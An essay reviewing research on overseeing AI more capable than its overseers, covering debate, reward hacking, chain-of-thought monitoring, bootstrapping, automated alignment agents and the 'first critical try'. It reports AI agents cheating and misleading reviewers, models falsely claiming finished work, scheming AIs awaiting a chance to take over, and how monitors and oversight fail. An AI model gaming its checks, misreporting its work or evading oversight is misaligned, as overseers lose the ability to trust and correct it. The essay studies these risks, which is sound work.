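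Burns and colleagues (2023) studied weak-to-strong generalisation by training a strong model on a weaker one's answers and testing whether it would do better than its teacher or just copy its mistakes. Elasky and colleagues cite the work as evidence that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities. But bringing out those abilities is different from checking the model's work, because a student that does better than its teacher may give answers the teacher can't evaluate. If the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, a capable student might also learn that pattern.

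### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps in some experiments and not in others. In their version, one model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second labels the solution correct or incorrect, and a weaker model judges. They scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two scores, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the average by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two.

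In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic said without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, better AI would make it easier to find a good critic and might not help a human judge who can't check what the critic says.

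Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people judging scientific and technical subjects outside their expertise. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and about half the judges began with a mistaken general view of the subject. Before the debate, 41.3% of the judges chose the right one of two statements. Afterwards 57.6% did, which is still only 7.6 percentage points better than guessing. Consultancy produced no improvement. Groups of judges who combined their answers by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

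Their results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests that the weakest judges may do better if the two AIs work through their disagreement together. With one pair of AIs, this method beat debate by an average of 6.3% for the weakest judges but did about 3% worse for stronger ones.

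Debaters can also influence people without giving them better reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Manipulative rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The effect in ordinary debates may be smaller, because the researchers used only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

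### Training against a weaker judge

A judge's weaknesses matter more in training, because the system has thousands of chances to learn what the judge will accept. It may then get better at earning approval without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train.

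Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it in that role for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

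(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The higher peak probably matters less than the fact that accuracy stayed near it. Without an answer key, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so they would not know when to stop training.

This success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also found that a critic could learn to recognise correct answers but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of them, which is some evidence against the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. When they made the judge weaker, the model learned to exploit it faster, but letting the model answer its critic in an extra round made up for much of the difference. Elasky and colleagues found that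 rebuttals had no measurable effect on judging, so the extra rounds may be useful mainly in training.

### How fast does oversight fail as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability gap. They had language models of different strengths play four games, in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the overseer's rating in a game is D points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

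1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

An overseer 400 points behind faces odds of 10^(400/400) to 1, or 10 to 1, so it wins 1 game in 11 (about 9%). It wins about 24% of the time at 200 points behind and about 1% at 800.

Each model also has a general rating, based on how people rate its answers on the website Chatbot Arena. A 400-point gap in this rating does not always mean a 400-point gap in a particular game. In tic-tac-toe, it makes no difference once both players know perfect play. In other games, extra intelligence may help the overseer more or less than it helps its opponent. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted a separate line for each role in each game and used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed at a general gap of 400 points.

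| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, find the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters has the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would succeed half the time by tossing a coin, so its higher success rate may not mean that it is much safer than the other games. All four figures include the benefit of a chain of intermediate overseers wherever the model predicts that one would help.

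These are estimates, not measured results. In the programming games the models actually played, even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate seems to depend heavily on extending the fitted lines. Stronger attackers did better because they made working flaws more often, not because they hid them better. In the main debate experiment, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling judges. The size of the capability gap therefore matters less in some tasks than in others, and developers can partly choose which tasks their oversight depends on.

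### Wider gaps, deception and unknown answers

None of these experiments had an overseer as far below the AI in ability as people would be below a superintelligence. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself, and the model it judged reached about 75%. The gap was wider in one pairing tested by Elasky and colleagues, where the debater solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles and the judge solved 12.5%. Debate still helped there, but the judge could understand the puzzles and check particular objections. A person might be unable to understand a superintelligence's plan or check objections to it.

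The experiments also provide little evidence about systems that mislead people for reasons of their own. Engels and colleagues told models to play a deceiver. Kenton and colleagues told a model to give wrong answers, but training with a judge made it ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They call this a relatively mild test and did not try it on a model that had learned to mislead in earlier training. A system that could tell it was being tested might behave differently outside the test. Debate protects the judge only if the debaters compete, which is far from certain when both are copies of one model. Other researchers study safeguards meant to limit the harm a model can do even if it is untrustworthy.

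Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only if they know the right answers. Kenton and colleagues hid the answers from the judge and the debaters during debate training, but needed those answers to discover that the judge had become unreliable. They warn that when questions have no clear answer, people may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning. Researchers can partly make up for the lack of known answers by testing non-experts on questions that experts can answer, or by using forecasts and waiting to see what happens. But no expert could supply the answers for a superintelligence's most advanced work, and forecasts about a ten-year strategy would take ten years to score.

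### Reading the system's reasoning

Overseers who can't judge an answer may still learn something from how the AI reached it. Many models write a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. If the research AI recommended a drug trial and wrote in its chain of thought about hiding a side effect, the managers could tell that something was wrong without understanding the chemistry.

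Reading a model's chain of thought works as a check only while the text reflects the reasoning that determines what the model does. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) says that OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor this way than earlier models. It also cites work that found more capable models harder to monitor. If that pattern continues, this check will become less reliable as the capability gap widens.

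*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible reasons why a model's written reasoning becomes harder to monitor. Developers may train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, which can change what the model writes without changing what it does. They may also accidentally let the reasoning influence a grade. Even if they grade only the final answer, training can still affect the reasoning because the same model writes both. Some models also do part of their reasoning without putting it into words. Looped models, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, may do more of this.

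Developers can avoid some of these causes, for example by never grading the chain of thought. They can also choose designs that put more of the reasoning into words, but the resulting models may be slower or less capable than ones that reason internally.

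## Can each generation of AI help to control the next?

Oversight gets harder as the capability gap widens, but the overseers can improve too. If AI advances in steps, people can use the systems they already trust to examine the next ones, so nobody has to control a system far more capable than every available overseer. This gradualist approach works only if each step is small enough for one generation to check the next, and errors do not build up along the way.

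### Turbojets and slightly worse versions

In an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun compares fears of a superintelligence that takes over as soon as someone switches it on to a story in which the builders of the first transatlantic jet put a thousand people on board without testing it. Engineers in fact spent decades refining airliners. He has also rejected the idea that anyone could "solve" alignment in four years, because nobody solves turbojet safety once and for all.

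Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, finds aviation less reassuring in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025). Commercial airlines now have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years for deaths per passenger-kilometre to fall about a hundredfold. Barak says that AI developers don't have 50 years and have no single outcome to track, such as a safe landing. So aviation shows that people can make a complicated machine safe by refining it, but not that they can do it quickly.

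Another of LeCun's views also fits poorly with the gradualist case. In a conversation with James Manyika of Google, *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says that the field needs a few conceptual breakthroughs before it reaches superintelligence. This may give people more time, but if superintelligence depends on ideas nobody has had yet, practice on today's models may teach them less about it. Barak expects advanced AI to be largely a scaled-up version of current models, in which case the lessons are more likely to carry over.

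Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that AI will improve continuously, without a sudden jump, during *takeoff*, the period in which it goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the world.

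In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano thinks training would work against an AI hiding its abilities until it is strong enough to win, because developers keep rewarding systems for impressive results. He also expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky expects sharper gains, partly by analogy with the evolution of primates, but Christiano thinks Yudkowsky applies the analogy badly.

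Christiano prefers to compare training with animal breeding, because breeders choose which traits to favour. He imagines people breeding humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, and always putting the smartest of the friendly ones in charge of the next round. He thinks the process might eventually break down, but only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

This argument is for continuous progress, which could still be fast. Christiano thinks the world could go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, or possibly months. He also grants that AI help doesn't make the alignment problem go away, since if people can't solve it, it's not clear why AIs would.

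### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

In July 2023 OpenAI put AI assistance at the centre of its long-term safety plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, running it on vast amounts of computing power and using it to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI would use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, would automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal processing, and would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and set a deadline of four years.

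OpenAI's team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024), writing in Fortune, cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power. One said OpenAI had never made clear whether that meant 20% every year or 20% spread over four years. After resigning, Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" (quoted in Lawfare).

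OpenAI abandoned the arrangement before anyone could learn whether the plan would work. That is weak evidence about whether bootstrapping is possible, and stronger evidence about whether a company under competitive pressure will keep funding it. Work on the idea continued after the team ended. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune (2024) listed among the safety researchers who later left OpenAI, moved to a rival company, Anthropic, where he co-authored one of the main studies of automated alignment research.

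### How bootstrapping would work

*Bootstrapping* means using each generation of trusted AI to help check or align a more capable one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a version of it. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and they set out the plan in order to criticise it:

1. Developers build a first research agent, Agent 0, and satisfy themselves that it is not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
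2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to align and test a more capable system, Agent 1.
3. The researchers combine all the evidence into an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the team that examines Agent 2.
5. They repeat the process, and people delegate more of the research each time.

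The drug company's managers, for example, could ask last year's research AI to look for faults in this year's, since the older AI could follow chemistry that they can't. But they need good reason to trust the older AI, and the first AI in the chain has no trusted predecessor to check it.

Even an honest Agent 1 could do a poor job of examining Agent 2. Bowkis and colleagues therefore say that the assessment of each agent must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that agent's research well enough to assess the next agent.

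### The arithmetic of ten handovers

Call a handover sound if the new system really is trustworthy enough to help with the next one. If each handover has a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are sound is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If each of ten independent steps has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. At 95% each, it falls to about 0.60, so the process fails about four times in ten. Nobody has measured how reliable each step really is.

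Developers could take smaller steps, but they would then need more of them. Replacing ten steps with twenty helps only if it cuts the risk at each step by more than about half. If each of ten handovers has a 5% risk of failure, all ten succeed with probability 0.60. With twenty handovers, that probability rises to 0.67 if the risk is 2% each, but falls to 0.54 if it is 3%.

The handovers may not be independent. Suppose every handover relies on the same test for scheming, and there is a 5% chance that the test is worthless. If nothing else can go wrong, there is a 95% chance that all ten handovers are sound and a 5% chance that none is. A shared weakness therefore makes complete success more likely than independent risks of the same size would.

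Success at one stage can also make failure at another more likely. For example, a company with a fixed budget might spend it on catching crude faults, the main danger in early systems, or on catching deception, the main danger in later ones. In the extreme case, no two failures ever happen together, so the ten risks of 5% add up to 50%, leaving a 50% chance of complete success.

Correcting unsound handovers may matter more than any of this. Suppose each handover has a 95% chance of being sound, and people notice four out of five unsound ones in time to return to the previous system and try again. Each attempt then has a 4% chance of a failure that they catch and a 1% chance of one that they miss. The chance that a handover eventually turns out sound is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.01), or about 99%.

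| Assumption about ten handovers | Chance that all end up sound |
|---|---|
| Independent, 5% risk each | 0.60 |
| Independent, 1% risk each | 0.90 |
| 5% risk each, all from one shared flaw | 0.95 |
| 5% risk each, failures never coincide | 0.50 |
| Independent, 5% risk each, people catch and repair four failures in five | 0.90 |

However, a shared flaw also makes repair less likely. If a worthless test lets Agent 3 through, the same test will not reveal the mistake when Agent 3 helps to examine Agent 4. A scheming Agent 3 could also sabotage the work on its successor, so one missed failure might spoil every later handover. On this calculation, developers therefore have a better chance if they use several unrelated kinds of test, keep earlier systems available and limit what a new system can do until others have checked it. The calculation also assumes that mistakes become apparent while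 people can still correct them.

### AI systems that do safety research

Bootstrapping requires AIs that can do useful alignment research, and there is now some evidence that they can. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduces faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

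In the most detailed study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, power seeking and giving in to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and shared its score with the other agents.

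Chen and colleagues took precautions against false success. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a separate AI monitor read their code before it ran. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents.

The leading method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers tested further also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly did well in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, which the researchers ran with Petri, an auditing tool.

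The agents outperformed people, but the comparison favoured the agents. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect one, while the human proposals closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people's proposals, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one, and the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. It does show that agents can search through many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

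In an experiment closer to bootstrapping, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

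This result supports step 2 of the plan, in which one system helps to align the next. But the comparison probably overstates how well Sonnet did, because Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that produced the score. The early version had also already had some alignment training. And people had chosen the ten faults and how to measure them, so Sonnet did not have to judge whether its successor was safe overall, which is the task in step 3.

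The researchers also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. None of the methods in the main results came from cheating. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most cases because the agents still tend to reveal cheating in their written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

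Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and they acknowledge that their tests are only a proxy for how a model behaves in real use. They also expect alignment research to slow down. Half an hour of training is enough to study sycophancy in a small model, but some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days. Alignment might then keep improving but fall behind capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

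### The research that people can least check

The agents in this study had a score to improve. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the parts of alignment research that have no reliable score. They call these *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, meaning tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how far the results of an honesty test on a weak model apply to a stronger one. They argue that an agent trained to win human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, so its remaining mistakes will mostly be ones people miss, even if it isn't scheming.

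Some of those mistakes may not look like human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that designs a test for scheming and saves it under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Agents also produce more research than people can read carefully.

Even research without mistakes can lead to a false conclusion if people combine it badly. Suppose ten papers each find that Agent 1 is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be 0.3^10, or about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong could be as high as one in ten. Copies of one model share the same training, so they are especially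 likely to share assumptions that nobody has noticed.

There is some evidence that current systems misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but the objection concerns what happens when they can't.

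Christiano would probably disagree with part of this, because he thinks that in almost every field of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing it. That seems right for a new training method, which people can try out, but it is less clear for a judgement about whether the evidence shows that a system is safe, because nobody can deploy the system in a dangerous setting just to find out.

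The study by Chen and colleagues does not settle the disagreement, because they chose faults that existing tests can measure. Bowkis and colleagues suggest more direct tests, such as asking non-experts to supervise agents on questions that experts can answer, or giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. They show that bootstrapping could fail without anyone noticing, but they do not estimate how likely this is. Human researchers must also make these judgements, and they make mistakes too. For example, physicists believed for decades in an invisible medium that carried light.

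### Waiting for an AI scientist

Barak supports using AI in safety research but doubts that people can leave alignment to an "AI scientist". He criticises the plan to build an AI that is expert at AI research, have it solve alignment and only then deploy powerful systems. He expects no clear interval between building that AI and deploying powerful systems. He thinks that by the time AI is superhuman at safety research, people will already be using it throughout society, including where it could do enormous harm.

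This is awkward for gradualists because it follows from the continuity they rely on. Smooth progress gives each generation a predecessor only slightly weaker than itself, but it also means there is no warning when it is time to stop and let the AI scientist catch up.

Barak also doubts that one brilliant idea will make AI safe. He compares the problem to computer security, where protection depends on many layers and people take years to adopt known improvements. One example is MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew in 1996 that it had weaknesses, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Even if an AI scientist found a solution overnight, people would still need the means to put it into practice.

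These objections are strongest against a plan that waits for an AI scientist. They don't rule out bootstrapping that starts early and continues alongside other safety work, which is close to what Barak recommends. He wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety at all times. OpenAI's experience with Superalignment suggests that developers may struggle to keep even a promise to do this.

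### Is progress gradual?

Recent measurements of AI progress differ. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, began rising faster in 2024 and has risen fairly steadily since. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In the group's September 2026 figures, the rate since September 2024 is 14 points a year.

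METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Others have since estimated a doubling time closer to four months. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and by then one model had scored at least that.

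Other tests have also become too easy to measure further progress. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 it was 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Such scores are hard to use as evidence for or against gradual progress, because they stay near zero until AI systems can solve some of the problems and level off once they can solve nearly all of them. The rise in between can look sudden even if ability grew smoothly.

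The share of AI research led by AI is the measure that matters most for bootstrapping, and it has recently risen the most steeply. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figure calls for some caution. In a small independent test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both of the agents' results.

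These figures are evidence against the idea that AI has so far leapt from harmless to superhuman in a single step. They do not rule out such a leap in future, particularly if AI comes to do most AI research, and they do not show that people can keep up. On the Epoch index, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158. The best systems improve by 14 or 15 points a year, so they gain two points in about seven weeks. Sonnet's 60 hours of work would fit easily into that time, but people might need longer to judge carefully whether to trust the new model.

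Suppose a person needs one hour to review work that would have taken a human expert eight. If the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, a single task would take an expert 64 hours after one year and 512 after two. At the same rate, reviewing the 512-hour task would take 64 hours, or more than a week and a half of full-time work, even without a sudden jump in AI capability. Reviewers could ask trusted AIs to do more of the checking, but they would then depend more heavily on the earlier handovers.

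Developers can also delay the next generation until people have finished examining the last one. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* argues that most hopes of this kind look much better if AI projects move cautiously than if they race. If each assessment took six months, systems would advance by about seven points on the Epoch index between handovers at the current rate. That is more than three times the gap between Sonnet and Opus, so developers would have to slow down to keep each step as small as that gap.

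## Will mistakes show themselves while they can still be corrected?

Slower progress gives people more time to examine each generation of AI, but this helps only if they find the faults that matter. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that some faults will first appear in a system powerful enough to make the harm permanent. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument had a partial test in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers and their developers had to notice, stop them and correct the cause.

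### The first critical try

The *first critical try* is the first time a system could cause irreversible catastrophe if its alignment or control failed. Until then, developers can study a system's mistakes and retrain it. They can't do this with a system that could kill everyone, because a bad enough mistake would leave nobody to learn from it. So when they first rely on their methods for a dangerous system, they will have tested those methods only on safer ones.

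*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls this the gap between before and after. In a passage quoted in Steven Adler's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap." After the gap, those ideas have to work the first time.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares thinks aligning a superintelligence is impossible, as Yudkowsky's remark about having 200 years to work suggests. He thinks that with a textbook from a century in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work, people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. His example of such an idea comes from neural networks. For decades, most of them used a complicated mathematical function that made large networks hard to train. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked far better.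 Yudkowsky expects people to still be using the equivalent of the old function on the first critical try. Adler adds that Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

Yudkowsky doesn't demand perfection either. In the version of the essay on MIRI's website, he says he would accept an AI that performed some enormous, useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His claim is therefore about known methods and the time available, so someone who thinks control is possible in principle could agree with all of it.

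The book supports the argument with engineering projects that allow no repairs. Engineers can test a Mars lander's parts on Earth, but the whole craft first enters the Martian atmosphere when it arrives. Adler mentions the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed. Still, engineers sometimes succeed the first time. In 2012 NASA successfully lowered the Curiosity rover to the surface of Mars on cables from a hovering, rocket-powered platform, though nobody had been able to rehearse the full landing on Earth.

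NASA could calculate how Martian gravity and air would affect the rover, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how training affects a model's aims. Adler similarly argues that physicists know the exact rate at which a nuclear reactor's chain reaction starts to grow out of control, while nobody knows at what level of ability an AI becomes extremely dangerous. Having only one try is therefore most alarming without a good theory, and a better theory would help even if there were still only one try.

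Detecting a failure early and switching the AI off might give people a second try, but Adler answers that the detection and the switch would then have to work the first time. He says he is torn, though, because extra layers ought to add some protection. The layers probably deserve more weight than he gives them, if they don't share a weakness. People can also test parts of a shutdown system, such as whether the power goes off, without a dangerous AI present. But an AI that can plan around one safeguard may be able to plan around the others.

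### Stakes can jump when ability does not

An AI's capability and the stakes of its mistakes can jump separately. AlphaZero surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and this put nobody in danger. But if the drug company connects its research AI to the factories that supply half the country's hospitals, the AI's mistakes can reach millions of patients, even though it is no more capable than it was the day before.

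Gradual progress does not remove the first critical try, though many people think it does. Even if an AI's abilities grew by the same small amount every month, there would still be some month in which it, or a group of AIs, first became able to overpower people.

Whether its behaviour would change in that month depends on why it behaved well before. A tennis club's treasurer might look after £200 for years without stealing any. If she is honest, she will probably be honest with £200 million as well. But if she only thought £200 wasn't worth the risk, her record is almost no evidence of what she would do at a bank.

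Many AI faults are accidents, such as misreading an order. For these, crossing the threshold is just another change of setting, and perhaps a small one if the AI's abilities have barely changed. A scheming AI that behaves well only because it couldn't get away with anything else is more like the second treasurer. The new setting is dangerous because the AI could now get away with misbehaving, and that same opportunity changes its behaviour. Yudkowsky makes this point about an AI that sees a realistic option of killing and replacing its programmers. He thinks this option may first arise only when the AI is already fully dangerous.

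Optimists can reply that the disposition to wait for an opportunity to take over is itself a fault, and that an AI might have it long before it could succeed. If developers have kept successive models from scheming, there seems to be no general reason why their methods should suddenly fail at the level where a takeover becomes possible. But this reply holds only if the methods really were working up to that point and people could tell.

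### Early warnings, many AIs and a few more years

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn something about it from earlier failures. Researchers can, for example, train small models that deceive people, then practise detecting the deception. Christiano also denies that alignment methods must carry over from weak systems to strong ones in a single large jump, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

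Yudkowsky doubts that practice will cover enough of the problems. He guesses that around half of the problems with superintelligence would first appear after AI systems start deceiving their programmers. To study a late problem early, people would have to foresee it, reproduce it in a weak system and find a solution that still works in a strong one. Christiano replies that deception is the problem to worry about first, because people lose anyway if they don't solve it, and once they do, they can study the remaining problems in systems that don't hide them.

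I think Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange, although some faults could still appear too late to be corrected. Yudkowsky offers one half only as what someone might guess in ignorance, and it can't support much confidence either way.

If Christiano is right that slightly weaker versions come first, dangerous AIs will also arrive alongside other AIs, and people might have both warnings and capable help. But a group of AIs can become strong enough to defeat humans together. If developers trained them in similar ways, they may share the same fault, and people would then need to predict how the whole group behaves when it first becomes that strong.

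If AIs stayed near human level for several years, safety researchers could put large numbers of them to work, and governments would have time to see what was happening. Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares think this would make an AI takeover several times less likely. Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody knows how long this period would last, and that developers might spend it racing each other. They also say that however long people practise on systems that can't kill them, they must eventually rely on what they learned when they face a system that can.

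This last answer is correct, but it doesn't address the critics' point. A window of years doesn't remove the first critical try, just as years of simulator training don't remove a pilot's first real landing. The window should improve the chance that the first try succeeds, but the two sides disagree about how much.

*IABIED Book Review* collects several broader objections to the book. Some critics call its predictions unfalsifiable and compare its method to theology. Others say that neural networks tolerate changes better than rockets do. Researchers can often swap two neighbouring layers with little loss of performance, but nobody can swap a rocket's fuel tank for a fin. Critics also point out that today's chatbots are mostly helpful and understand human values fairly well. The reviewer answers that aligning a superintelligence could be vastly harder than aligning a chatbot, and finds the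 book somewhat more convincing than its critics, but isn't very certain.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of unfalsifiability by separating "hard calls" from "easy calls". Nobody can predict the path of every molecule in a glass of ice water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. They consider it an easy call that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would escape control. However, people are sure that ice will melt because they have seen it happen many times. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so this prediction has to rest on theory and on evidence from weaker systems.

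### Would a problem as easy as the steam engine still be fatal?

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, once drew a scale of how difficult alignment might be, with building the steam engine as one of the easier levels. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks developers could handle alignment if it only required training away faults that are easy to detect. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even then "we likely still die".

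The essay's evidence is the history of the steam engine. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and it had many problems that later inventors had to fix. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes and allegedly drove it into a wall. Pumps stand still, so they had never needed brakes. Cugnot could repair his machine, but seventy years of work on pumps would not have saved him if his first mistake had been fatal.

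A combination lock shows why the number of tries matters. Anyone patient enough can open a three-digit lock by trying all 1,000 combinations. With only one try, the chance is one in a thousand. But if practice on similar, harmless locks had revealed the first two digits, the chance would be one in ten. Much of the dispute about the first critical try is about how much people can learn beforehand.

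Commenters on the essay raised some good objections. Olah's scale may measure the total difficulty of success, in which case it already accounts for the lack of retries. Another commenter granted that a new fatal fault could appear at any step but asked why one should *probably* appear at the next step if none had appeared at the last few. The essay also argues that people can't understand how an AI that can out-think them will think. This seems too strong, because people may be able to learn whether the AI stays within its permissions without knowing how it thinks. When the essay assumes both that alignment is easy and that the methods carry over, it puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10%. That risk would be unacceptable in a machine such as a steam engine, but it doesn't make extinction "likely".

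In the essay's other scenario, a developer knows how to align the system but doesn't take the time to do it, perhaps because a rival is close behind. This failure doesn't depend on a surprise, so making faults easy to detect wouldn't help.

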